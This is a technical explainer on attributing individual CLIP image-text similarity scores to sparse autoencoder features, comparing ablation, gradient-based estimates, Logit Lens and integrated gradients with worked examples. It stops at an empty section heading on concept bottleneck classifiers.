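# Attributing single CLIP predictions to sparse autoencoder features

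## CLIP, sparse autoencoders and what it means to use a concept

CLIP is a neural network that takes a picture and a piece of text and returns a number for how well the two match, without any explanation. OpenAI published it in 2021, and developers have since built it into systems for image search and captioning, and into classifiers for skin lesions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, simpler network that rewrites CLIP's internal activations as a list of active features, many of which seem to correspond to things people have words for, such as car crashes or golden retrievers. Feature attribution then estimates how much each feature contributed to the number CLIP returned for one picture and one text.

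People tend to summarise the result in sentences like "CLIP used the stripes to recognise the zebra". This claim is stronger than it looks, and what would support it depends on how CLIP computes its score and what a feature is.

### How CLIP scores a picture against a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors with the same number of dimensions so that they can be compared directly. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raised the cosine between each image and its own text and lowered the cosine between that image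 and the other 32,767 texts. The model received pictures of zebras with texts that happened to contain the word, but no definition of a zebra. Later models such as SigLIP follow the same basic plan, and the term "CLIP-style model" covers all of them.

Most SAE research on CLIP concerns versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design. The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 49 patches of 32 by 32. The encoder multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The encoder also includes a class token, a vector that corresponds to no patch and starts out identical for every picture.

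All the tokens pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base size, 24 in the Large). Each layer has an attention step, in which every token can take in information from every other token, and a step that processes each token on its own. The class token collects information about the picture through attention. The patch tokens do too, so in a late layer, the token that began as a patch of the zebra's ear may hold information about the grass.

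After the last layer CLIP keeps only the class token. Call it $x$. The model normalises it (the LayerNorm step, which centres and rescales its entries), multiplies it by a projection matrix $W$ to get the image vector $z$, and takes the cosine with the text vector $t$:

$$y = \frac{z \cdot t}{\|z\|\,\|t\|}, \qquad z = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)\,W$$

The number $y$ is the similarity score. Zero-shot classification, meaning classification without labelled training examples for the task, uses only these scores. The user puts each possible class into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", CLIP scores the picture against each sentence, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2 percent accuracy this way on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

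Explaining a similarity score is different from explaining a classification. CLIP turns scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a learned factor, capped at 100 during training, and applying a softmax. At the cap, a score 0.02 higher for "zebra" than for "horse" makes "zebra" about seven times as probable, so tiny changes in a score can matter a good deal. But something in the picture that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the choice between them. From here on, the prediction to explain is the similarity score unless stated otherwise.

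The wording of the text also affects the score. The template alone raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and a bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. An explanation of a CLIP score therefore always concerns one picture paired with one particular text.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

In a Large vision transformer the class token is a list of 1,024 numbers. Reading them one at a time does not help much, because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few items from a much longer catalogue. In the notation of Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, who adapted an attribution method from language models to CLIP:

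$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Each $i$ indexes a feature. Its decoder direction $v_i$ is a vector that stays the same for every picture, and its activation $a_i$ is a number that depends on the picture. Most features have zero activation on most pictures. The bias $b$ is a constant. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to rebuild, so the equation holds exactly however bad the SAE is. Retraining tests are needed to determine how large $\varepsilon$ gets and how much of CLIP's behaviour it accounts for.

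The activations come from a simple encoder. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, subtract the bias from $x$, multiply the result by a learned matrix, add an offset for each feature and set every negative result to zero. Training then adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

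Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, which is $x$ without the error term. The first part penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activation, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the second relative to the first. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions. SAE builders usually also fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise training could halve the activations and double the lengths of the directions, which would shrink the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

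Top-k SAEs enforce sparsity by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting all others to zero. Dreyer and colleagues use 30,000 features with $k$ = 64, so about one feature in 500 can be active for any picture. A feature's activation therefore depends partly on the other features, because it is set to zero if 64 of them score higher, whatever the picture shows.

What counts as "a few" active features also depends on the model. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) counted 300 to 700 active features per patch token in penalty-based SAEs, against 20 to 50 per token for the language model GPT-2. Forcing the number down may not be enough to give each feature a single meaning. In the companion work *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) still found features with several unrelated meanings in top-k SAEs that allowed 64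 or 128 active features, and suspected that images may need more.

Neither training objective contains a label, a text or a similarity score. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$, which holds plenty of information unrelated to whether the picture matches "zebra". A feature can therefore help reconstruct $x$ and still be irrelevant to the score.

The method came to vision from language models. Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas published early SAEs for CLIP as blog posts in 2024. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained one on the image vectors of 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. It had 163,840 features, of which only about 58,000 were ever active, and it accounted for 88 percent of the variance. To check what a feature did, he changed its activation and had an image generator draw a picture from the edited vector. A human judge looked at 200 randomly chosen features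 and found that the drawing clearly showed the change in 88 percent of cases. This is decent evidence that the features carry visual meaning, but it tests their effect on an image generator and is only weak evidence about CLIP's own scores. Fry found, as Joseph and colleagues did later, that replacing CLIP's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction sometimes lowers the model's loss, so it performs slightly better with part of its information missing. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but call the mechanism unclear.

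### Where to attach it

An SAE can read any token at any layer, and the choice settles what kind of question it can answer.

Dreyer and colleagues attach their sparse autoencoder to the class token after the last layer. Only the normalisation, the projection and the cosine then lie between a feature and the score, so one can write down the whole path between them. But the class token has no location, so a stripe feature there could show that stripes raised the "zebra" score but not where in the picture they were. Dreyer and colleagues also concede that they may miss what happens in earlier layers.

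Patch tokens roughly preserve location in the image, so Stevens and colleagues, who train SAEs on them, can highlight the patches where a feature is active. However, a feature at an earlier layer has to pass through all the remaining attention steps before it reaches the class token, which makes its effect on the score harder to work out. Features also change with depth. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which trained SAEs at six depths of a 24-layer CLIP model, describes colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes near the end. An SAE on an early layer might therefore have a feature for black and white stripes but none for zebras.

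Standard CLIP discards the patch tokens from its last layer, so changing one of them cannot affect the ordinary similarity score. *CFM* (2026) applies an SAE to each of these tokens, after processing them to sharpen their spatial detail, and finds concepts located in particular regions of the image. These features can only explain a model that uses the patch tokens to produce its output.

Other designs pool the tokens. *FailSAE* (2026) runs an SAE over every token in the second-to-last layer, averages each feature's activation across the image, and passes the largest averages to another network that predicts whether CLIP will misclassify the image. Averaging discards where in the image each feature was active, and it dilutes a feature that is strong in only one or two patches. The features that help predict a failure also may not have caused it.

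A patch-level feature does not necessarily describe its patch. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) separates features that hold local information from features that hold information about the wider image, and both kinds occur in patch tokens. With depth, an SAE uses more features to describe the class token and fewer to describe the patch tokens, which Joseph and colleagues interpret as information moving from the patches into the class token.

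### Four claims about a zebra

Suppose that a photograph shows a zebra standing in dry grass, that CLIP gives it a high score against "zebra", and that someone explains the score by pointing to a feature with the label "stripes". The explanation contains four claims:

- There are stripes in the picture.
- A feature for stripes is active.
- That feature changed the score.
- "Stripes" is the right name for the feature.

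None of these guarantees the one after it.

Stripes can be in plain view while no stripe feature is active. The SAE may have no such feature, or a top-k rule may have cut it, or the token in question may not carry the information. Stevens and colleagues give a real case of a concept without a dependable feature. In CLIP they found a feature that responds to car accidents, plane crashes and even cartoon crashes. They then searched DINOv2, a vision model trained without any text, for its counterpart, and the closest feature they could find failed to respond to some of the same pictures. The crashes were there all the same. (A search by hand can miss things, so this does not prove that DINOv2 lacks the concept.)

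A feature can be active without affecting the score. A feature for the dry grass in the photograph may be strongly active, and correctly so, while its decoder direction has almost no effect on the match with "zebra". Dreyer and colleagues saw signs of this when they switched features off in order of activation, strongest first. In the two largest models they tested, the first removal gave odd results, which they take to mean that some highly active features contribute nothing to the score or even lower it.

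Joseph and colleagues forced one feature at a time up to a very high activation and observed how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of thousands of words. Of the 12,000 features they tried in one late layer, 1,322 had a strong, focused effect. Some of the rest had almost none, perhaps because the feature is irrelevant to the output, because it only works together with others, or because the vocabulary lacks the right word. Forcing a feature far above its normal range shows what it could do, but not what it did at its actual level in one photograph. To say that a feature changed a particular score, we need to compare that score with what it would have been without the feature. Attribution formulas estimate that difference, and ablation measures it.

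A feature's name can also be wrong. Our "stripes" feature might really raise the score but respond to black and white contrast in general, or to the whole animal. The measured effect would be correct, but the claim that stripes caused it would be false. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to the Rio skyline, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Anyone who had seen only the Brazilian photographs would have called it "Brazil" by mistake. How researchers choose such names, usually with the help of another model, is a separate problem.

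The later claims do not imply the earlier ones either. Joseph and colleagues reproduce a known trick in which writing "tiger" across an ordinary photograph can shift CLIP's classification to tiger, even though the photograph shows no tiger. All four claims can also be true of a wrong prediction, because attribution explains the score CLIP gave, whether or not that score was right. If someone scores a photograph of a building site against "crane", meaning the bird, a correctly named feature for construction machinery may well raise the score. Dreyer and colleagues found many failures of this sort, including the compound "Egyptian cat".

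### One picture and many

The four claims need different amounts of data. Three are instance-level claims, meaning they are about a single photograph: that it contains stripes, that a feature is active and that the feature changed the score. The fourth, the feature's name, is a dataset-level claim. It describes what the feature responds to across pictures in general, so no single image can establish it, as the lamps show. Every attribution that reads as an English sentence ("the stripes raised the score") therefore combines a fact about one image with a generalisation over many.

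Other dataset-level claims are about effects. One can average a feature's attribution score over all the zebra pictures in a collection, or measure how accuracy changes over a test set when a certain cue appears. These figures are more stable than a reading from one image, and they are often what people want. A developer deciding whether to retrain a classifier, for example, cares about the pattern across many images.

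A pattern that holds on average across many pictures can be wrong about a single one. Suppose a stripe feature adds an average of 0.02 to the score across 100 zebra pictures. It might add 0.02 in every picture. It might add 0.04 in half of them and nothing in the rest, where the animal is too far away for the stripes to show. Or it might add 0.05 in 60 pictures and subtract 0.025 in the other 40. The average is the same in all three cases, but it matches the feature's effect on individual pictures only in the first.

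In their skin lesion study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate melanomas from other lesions, using the image vectors of a medical CLIP model. They found that features for a red or pink tint strongly influenced the prediction "not melanoma". When they added red to the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent. This is convincing evidence that the classifier relies on redness, but it still recognised about three in five melanomas with the added red. We can't tell from this result whether redness changed the prediction for any one patient's picture, shifted the score without changing the prediction, or had no effect.

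Generalizing from one image to many is also risky. Even if a careful ablation showed that stripes raised the score of our zebra photograph, the score of another zebra photograph could come from the animal's outline or a caption in the corner.

In CLIP's score, the contribution of the stripes depends in part on the grass, because the cosine divides by the length of the whole image vector and every active feature helps determine that length. A dataset-level figure would carry over to single images without trouble if each feature added a fixed amount to the score per unit of activation, whatever else was in the picture. One could then estimate that amount once and multiply it by the feature's activation in any new image.

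## How one similarity score is divided among features

A feature's effect on CLIP's score depends on both the picture and the text, so researchers have to calculate it separately for each pair. They can measure the effect exactly by removing the feature and recomputing the score, or they can use a gradient to estimate how the score would change. The two methods can give different answers even about whether a feature raised or lowered the score.

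### Removing one feature

Dreyer and colleagues define a feature's attribution as the difference between the score with the feature and the score without it:

$$R_j = y(x) - y(x - a_j v_j)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the similarity score that CLIP computes from the class token $x$. Exact ablation subtracts $a_j v_j$ from $x$, which sets the activation of feature $j$ to zero and leaves the other activations, the bias and the reconstruction error unchanged. The edited token then goes through the usual normalisation, projection and cosine. If the score drops, $R_j$ is positive, which means the feature was raising the score.

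"Exact" means only that the calculation involves no approximation. Removing one feature may produce a token that no photograph would, since a change to the image itself, such as painting out a zebra's stripes, would change many features at once. The SAE also does not run again after the edit, so under a top-k rule that keeps 64 features, 63 stay active and the 65th-ranked feature does not replace the one removed.

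Exact ablation takes very little compute at the last layer, where at most 64 features are active and each removal requires one normalisation, one matrix multiplication and one cosine. At earlier layers it takes much more, because each removal means running all the remaining layers again. With 49 patches and 300 to 700 active features per patch (the range Joseph and colleagues counted), a single layer would need roughly 15,000 to 34,000 runs for one image.

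### An estimate borrowed from language models

Researchers who study language models met the same problem earlier. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy one activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. Each copied activation needs its own run. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate all the effects together. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is how much the output changes per unit change in the activation, for very small changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activation's values in the two runs gives an estimate of the effect of copying it.

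The estimate covers all the patches with two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes every gradient at once. For GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times when patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to the connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and found it beat the existing automatic methods for locating the parts of a model that perform a task.

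Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, carried the idea over to sparse autoencoders. They treated each feature's activation as a part of the language model that one can change, and did the same with the reconstruction error, so that whatever the SAE had missed still got a score. Where they had only one input and no second prompt to copy from, they used zero as the replacement value. Dreyer and colleagues do the same in CLIP, which gives:

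$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Each feature's share of the similarity score is its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Because the gradient is measured at the current activation, it gives a reasonable estimate of how the score responds to small changes in the feature, but an unreliable one for large changes.

In practice, Nanda found that the estimate was good for small pieces, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as everything the model holds at one position. Marks and colleagues report that it was accurate for SAE features and SAE errors in most of their model but too low in the earliest layers. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe two classes of failure that produce false negatives, which are components that matter but get a score near zero. Nanda considers false negatives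 worse than false positives, because people use these scores to decide what to examine more closely and will not examine components with low scores. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats high scores as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation.

Tracing one feature's effect on another across SAEs at several layers raises a further problem, because the usual estimate assumes that the same features stay active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on five public pairs of top-k SAEs for small language models. Zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases, and the usual estimate misses every such change. On one pair, the median error in the predicted change of the next layer's activations was 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores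 1. Repeating the top-k selection after adding the predicted changes cut this error to 0.121. However, the corrected activations were worse at predicting the model's actual output on a grammar task, and exact recomputation was faster than the correction at the numbers of interventions that Li timed.

None of this affects a single SAE on CLIP's last class token, where no later SAE has to select its features again. There is also little reason to estimate a feature's effect there, because exact ablation takes so little compute. Dreyer and colleagues use the estimate at that position but note that their method applies at any layer.

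### How the estimate relates to Logit Lens

Before gradient-based methods, researchers commonly linked features to outputs with Logit Lens, which also came from work on language models. Logit Lens treats a feature as if it were the only thing in the class token and compares the result with the text. Dreyer and colleagues derive a formula that relates Logit Lens to activation times gradient and shows what each method leaves out.

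LayerNorm subtracts the average of a token's entries from each entry, divides by the length of what remains, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Dreyer and colleagues assume that this last bias is small enough to ignore. Apart from the division, the remaining steps are linear: processing a sum gives the same result as processing its parts and adding them up. The image vector $z$ is therefore also a sum, with one piece per feature:

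$$z = \sum_i c_i u_i, \qquad u_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_i)\,W, \qquad c_i = a_i\,\frac{\|v_i - \mu_{v_i}\|}{\|x - \mu_x\|}$$

The vector $u_i$ is the projected decoder direction, which is what the image vector would be if the class token contained only feature $i$. Each $\mu$ is the average of a vector's entries, and $c_i$ says how much of $u_i$ goes into the image vector. The SAE's bias and the reconstruction error get pieces of their own, as though they were two more features whose activation is always 1. Logit Lens is the cosine between a projected direction and the text:

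$$\ell_j(t) = \frac{u_j \cdot t}{\|u_j\|\,\|t\|}$$

Differentiating the similarity score with respect to $a_j$ and multiplying by $a_j$ then gives:

$$a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = \frac{c_j\|u_j\|}{\|z\|}\left(\ell_j(t) - y\,\frac{u_j \cdot z}{\|u_j\|\,\|z\|}\right)$$

The fraction in front of the brackets is the scaling factor, the length of the feature's piece divided by the length of the whole image vector. A barely active feature therefore gets a small score even if it matches the text well, whereas Logit Lens gives a feature the same value whether it is barely active or dominant.

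The correction term inside the brackets subtracts the current score multiplied by the cosine between the feature's projected direction and the image vector. Increasing a feature's activation pulls the image vector towards that feature's direction, which raises the score only if the feature matches the text well enough. The required match increases as the score rises and as the image vector comes to resemble the feature. If one feature makes up the entire image vector, its Logit Lens value equals the score and the cosine is 1, so its attribution is zero even though the score comes from that feature alone.

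Suppose the zebra photograph scores 0.30 against "zebra", and that stripes and dry grass each have a piece one fifth as long as the image vector and a cosine of 0.35 with it. The correction term is then 0.35 × 0.30, or 0.105, for both. If stripes have a Logit Lens value of 0.25, their attribution is 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.105), or +0.029. If grass has a value of 0.02, its attribution is −0.017. Exact ablation gives +0.036 and −0.012, so the estimate has the right sign for both features and is within 0.01 of each exact value.

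Grass has a slightly positive match with the text "zebra", so its negative score does not mean that grass is evidence against zebras. The score is negative because the grass part of the image vector points in a direction mostly unrelated to the text, and the rest of the vector would match "zebra" better without it.

Logit Lens is the same for every picture, but the scaling factor and the correction term vary, so a stripe feature with the same activation in two photographs can raise the score in one and lower it in the other. The assumption about LayerNorm's bias affects only the formula used to explain the resulting numbers, because software computes the numbers themselves using the gradient of the real model, bias included.

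### Why the scores add up to zero

Attribution scores computed as activation times gradient on the last class token are not shares of the similarity score. For example, a score of +0.03 for stripes does not mean that stripes account for a tenth of a similarity score of 0.30. The argument for this is derived in this report and does not come from Dreyer and colleagues.

Multiply the whole class token by some positive number $s$. Its entries, their average and the length left after centring all grow by the same factor, so LayerNorm's division cancels $s$ and the output stays the same. The image vector does not change, and neither does the similarity score. In other words, $y(sx) = y(x)$ for every positive $s$. (Real LayerNorm code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is very slightly inexact. LayerNorm's learned bias makes no difference, because the model adds it after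 the division.)

If the score does not depend on $s$, its derivative with respect to $s$ is zero. Write $\nabla y$ for the vector of the score's gradients with respect to the entries of $x$. Then, at $s = 1$, the chain rule gives:

$$0 = x \cdot \nabla y = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} + b \cdot \nabla y + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla y$$

The second step replaces $x$ with its SAE decomposition. Activation times gradient, summed over all the features, the bias and the reconstruction error, is zero for every picture and every text, so a photograph that scores 0.35 has the same total as one that scores 0.05. If the features alone have a positive total, the bias and error together have a negative total of the same size.

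The result also applies to a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, since rescaling the class token leaves those vectors unchanged. In the skin lesion study, Dreyer and colleagues report mean relevances of 4.9 and 2.8 percent for the red and pink features. These figures may be useful for comparing features, but such percentages cannot add up to 100 once the bias and error are included.

A more general theorem points the same way. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied input times gradient, the same calculation applied to any layer's inputs. They checked it for conservation, the requirement that the scores add up to the output. They proved that LayerNorm always breaks conservation. The total on the input side of the layer equals the total on the output side multiplied by

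$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant in the code and $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the entries. The constant is normally far smaller than the variance, so almost nothing gets through. CLIP's cosine has the same effect, as it divides by a length too.

Nanda ran into this in practice. He expected gradient-based estimates of the effect of patching whole token vectors to be almost perfect near the end of a language model, because little computation remains there, but LayerNorm ruined them. LayerNorm's gradient is zero along the direction of its input vector, and a whole token vector lies entirely in that direction.

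Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant while computing gradients, and Nanda suggests the same. If one does this in CLIP's last step for both LayerNorm and the length of the image vector, the correction term disappears. What remains is Logit Lens multiplied by the scaling factor, and these numbers do add up to the similarity score, provided LayerNorm's bias is negligible. So shares exist, but they leave out something real. In the zebra example grass would get +0.004, a small positive share, although removing it raises the score. Nanda thinks that freezing the divisor is sound as long as the model does not use normalisation to compute anything important. In CLIP, dividing by the length is part of the definition of the score, which makes that condition hard to accept. (Some classifiers avoid the difficulty because their designers made the output a plain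 sum of concept contributions.)

### A case with three features

A toy case without LayerNorm, the projection, the bias or the error makes the disagreement between the two methods easy to check by hand. Three features at right angles to each other have activations 6, 2 and 3, so the image vector is (6, 2, 3), with length 7. The text vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0), with length 1. The score is (3.6 + 1.6) / 7, or 0.743.

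| Feature | Activation | Logit Lens | Exact ablation | Activation times gradient | Share with length frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.6 | +0.299 | −0.031 | 0.514 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.206 | +0.168 | 0.229 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −0.079 | −0.136 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.426 | 0 | 0.743 |

Feature 1 dominates the picture. Removing it costs more than removing either of the others, and yet activation times gradient gives it a negative score. To see why, keep the other two features fixed and vary the activation $a$ of feature 1:

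$$y(a) = \frac{0.6a + 1.6}{\sqrt{a^2 + 13}}$$

At $a = 0$ the score is 0.444. It rises to a maximum of 0.746 at $a = 4.875$, then falls to 0.743 at the actual activation of 6. The text is a mixture of features 1 and 2, so adding feature 1 first turns the image vector towards the text and then, past the maximum, turns it too far. The gradient at 6 reflects only the slight decline, so extrapolating it linearly to $a = 0$ predicts a score of 0.774 without feature 1, while the true score is 0.444.

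If the activation had been exactly 4.875, the estimate would have been zero, a false negative, because ablating the feature would still have lowered the score by 0.303. Nanda warns of a similar problem wherever an output has levelled off, because the slope there is flat even if the output changes a lot further away.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different changes. The gradient shows that slightly less of feature 1 would have raised the score a little, while ablation shows that removing it entirely would have lowered the score a lot. Someone who says "this feature raised the score" normally means compared with having none of it, so the ablation figure fits that claim.

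Exact ablation does not divide the score into shares either, as its effects here total 0.426. Each feature is removed while all the others remain, so the separate effects need not add up to the score. Nanda gives the example of a model that needs A or B, but not both. Removing either one alone does nothing, so single ablations would suggest that neither matters. If the model needs both, removing either one destroys the result, so each appears responsible for all of it.

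The sign error is a product of the toy case's proportions. Let $p_j$ be a feature's activation divided by the length of the image vector, and $t_j$ its Logit Lens value. For features at right angles, the two methods give:

$$R_j = y - \frac{y - p_j t_j}{\sqrt{1 - p_j^2}} \approx p_j t_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,p_j^2, \qquad a_j\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = p_j t_j - y\,p_j^2$$

The approximation holds when $p_j$ is small. The estimate and the exact change have the same leading term, but the estimate then subtracts about twice as much as it should. This error hardly matters when $p_j$ is small, because $p_j^2$ is then tiny. For feature 1, however, $p_j$ is 0.857, which is too large for the approximation. In a picture with 64 equally strong features, each $p_j$ is only one eighth. If the score is 0.30 and one of these features has a Logit Lens value of 0.2, removing it lowers the score by 0.0228.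 The estimate is 0.0203, which has the right sign and is about 11 percent too low.

Even then the totals differ. The squares of the $p_j$ add up to 1 however many features there are, so with many small features exact ablation sums to roughly half the score, while activation times gradient still sums to zero. The error for each feature is small, but the many errors all have the same sign, so they accumulate.

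Thirty thousand feature directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and a photograph may have one very strong feature among dozens of weak ones. The algebra alone suggests that the estimate is least reliable for the strongest features, which are the ones people most want to know about. Deletion tests are needed to measure how accurate the estimate is in CLIP itself.

### Integrated gradients

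If the slope at one point is misleading, an obvious remedy is to measure it at many points along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients on this principle. The method picks a baseline, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, accumulating gradients along the line. Applied to SAE activations, with $a'$ for the baseline activations, it gives:

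$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}\Big(a' + \alpha\,(a - a')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

The method is attractive because its scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Each score is therefore a share of that difference.

In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over $N$ steps, each of which needs its own gradients. Dreyer and colleagues use 10 steps in their comparison and estimate that the method takes about $N$ times as much computation as activation times gradient. When Marks and colleagues apply it to a whole language model, the extra computation also grows with the number of layers that have to run one after another, but the estimates in the early layers are clearly better. Ten steps may be too few in some settings. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) needed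 128 for its results to converge on AlexNet, an older image classifier, though those attributions were to pixels.

For CLIP's last class token, the choice of path matters more than the number of steps. If everything, including the bias and the error, grows from zero in proportion, the path only rescales the class token. The score is therefore the same all along the path, except at the starting point, where it is undefined because a zero vector has no direction. Each gradient is inversely proportional to the distance along the path, so halfway along it is twice as large as at the end. The integrated gradients therefore equal activation times gradient multiplied by a common factor, which grows without limit as the steps get finer. In the toy case, feature 1 would keep its negative sign.

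*Fast Axiomatic Attribution* shows that input times gradient matches integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation for a large family of networks, those whose output grows with some positive power of the input's scale. This family excludes cosine similarity, which does not grow with the input's scale.

There are two ways to avoid this problem. One is to keep the bias and the reconstruction error fixed and gradually add the features. The path then starts from a real vector, and the features' scores add up to the difference between the picture's score and the starting point's score. The other is to vary a single feature and hold the rest at their actual values. With enough steps, this gives the same result as exact ablation, because adding up a function's slopes between two points recovers the difference between its values there. In the toy case, ten steps starting at zero give 0.352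 for feature 1, compared with the true value of 0.299. The sign is right, but this approximation takes ten gradients, while removing the feature once gives the exact value.

### Which output, and compared with what

The attribution scores so far each explain one similarity score. But a zero-shot classifier picks the text with the highest similarity score, and a feature can raise that text's score while shrinking its lead, if it raises the runner-up's score more.

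A rival text added to the toy case has the vector (0.8, 0, −0.6). Its score is (4.8 − 1.8) / 7, or 0.429, so the first class, at 0.743, leads by 0.314. Removing feature 1 lowers the first class's score to 0.444 and the rival's to −0.499, which widens the lead to 0.943. The next table gives exact ablation results for both scores and the lead.

| Feature | Effect on first class's score | Effect on rival's score | Effect on the lead |
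|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.299 | +0.928 | −0.629 |
| 2 | +0.206 | −0.019 | +0.225 |
| 3 | −0.079 | −0.330 | +0.251 |

Feature 1 raises the first class's score the most, and feature 3 lowers it slightly. The order reverses for the choice between the two classes, where feature 3 favors the first class the most because it lowers the second class's score by more than it lowers the first's. Reading only the column for the first class's score would therefore give the wrong explanation of why the model preferred that class.

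Attribution to the difference between two scores is contrastive attribution. It needs no new method, since a feature's effect on the lead is its effect on one score minus its effect on the other, for exact ablation and for activation times gradient alike. For texts $A$ and $B$, Dreyer and colleagues' formula becomes:

$$\frac{c_j\|u_j\|}{\|z\|}\left(\ell_j(A) - \ell_j(B) - (y_A - y_B)\,\frac{u_j \cdot z}{\|u_j\|\,\|z\|}\right)$$

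The correction term now contains the lead instead of the whole score. When two classes have close scores, as they often do in CLIP, the correction is nearly zero, and the attribution depends mostly on whether the feature matches one text better than the other. In the zebra photograph, a feature for hooves and manes might have the same scaling factor and cosine as the stripes feature, and a Logit Lens value of 0.2 for both "zebra" and "horse". Its attribution for the zebra score alone would be +0.019. If "zebra" leads "horse" by 0.05, its attribution for the lead would be −0.0035, which is close to zero. The feature helps establish that the animal is some kind of horse but doesn't help CLIP tell the two classes apart.

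Language model researchers often choose an output that compares two possible answers. In one of Nanda's examples, John and Mary go to a store, John gives a bag to someone, and the model has to predict that person's name. The output is how much more strongly the model predicts "Mary" than "John". Anything that only makes a name more likely should favour both equally and cancel out. Marks and colleagues likewise use the difference in log probability between "is" and "are" to study subject-verb agreement in a model.

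Attributing the difference between two classes' scores leaves out features that support both classes equally. This is appropriate for explaining why CLIP chose "zebra" over "horse", but not for explaining why a search for "zebra" returned a particular photograph.

The choice of baseline affects the attribution as much as the choice of output does. Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE feature, since most features are at zero in most pictures. Against zero, feature 1 in the toy case contributed 0.299 to the first class's score. But suppose feature 1 is active in every picture of this class, usually at 5. Replacing the 6 with a 5 would raise the score by 0.003, so the extra activation slightly lowered the score compared with a typical picture. If the usual activation were 3, the replacement would lower the score by 0.018.

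Marks and colleagues use both kinds of baseline. They set features to zero when scoring them on a single input, and to their average over a dataset when testing whether a group of features accounts for the model's behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement in the literature on such choices and systematically tested how much the measured output and the replacement affect the results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also devote much of their advice to choosing the output and to the mistakes a poor choice can lead to.

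The claim "the stripes contributed 0.03" is ambiguous. It could mean that setting the stripe feature to zero lowers this photograph's "zebra" score by 0.03, that doing so narrows the lead of "zebra" over "horse" by 0.03, or that the photograph scores 0.03 higher than it would with the stripe feature at its average value. Readers can check the claim only if it specifies the output and the baseline.

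## Models in which concept contributions add up exactly

Neither activation times gradient, which sums to zero, nor exact ablation divides CLIP's similarity score into shares. Some researchers avoid the problem by changing the model. They build a classifier whose score for each class is a weighted sum of concept activations, so each concept's contribution is its weight times its activation, with nothing to approximate. The usual name for this design is a concept bottleneck model, because all information about the image has to pass through the list of concepts to reach the prediction. The score for class $k$ is:

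$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j + b_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of concept $j$ in the image, $w_{kj}$ is a weight that stays the same for every image, and $b_k$ is a constant for the class.

### A classifier with three concepts

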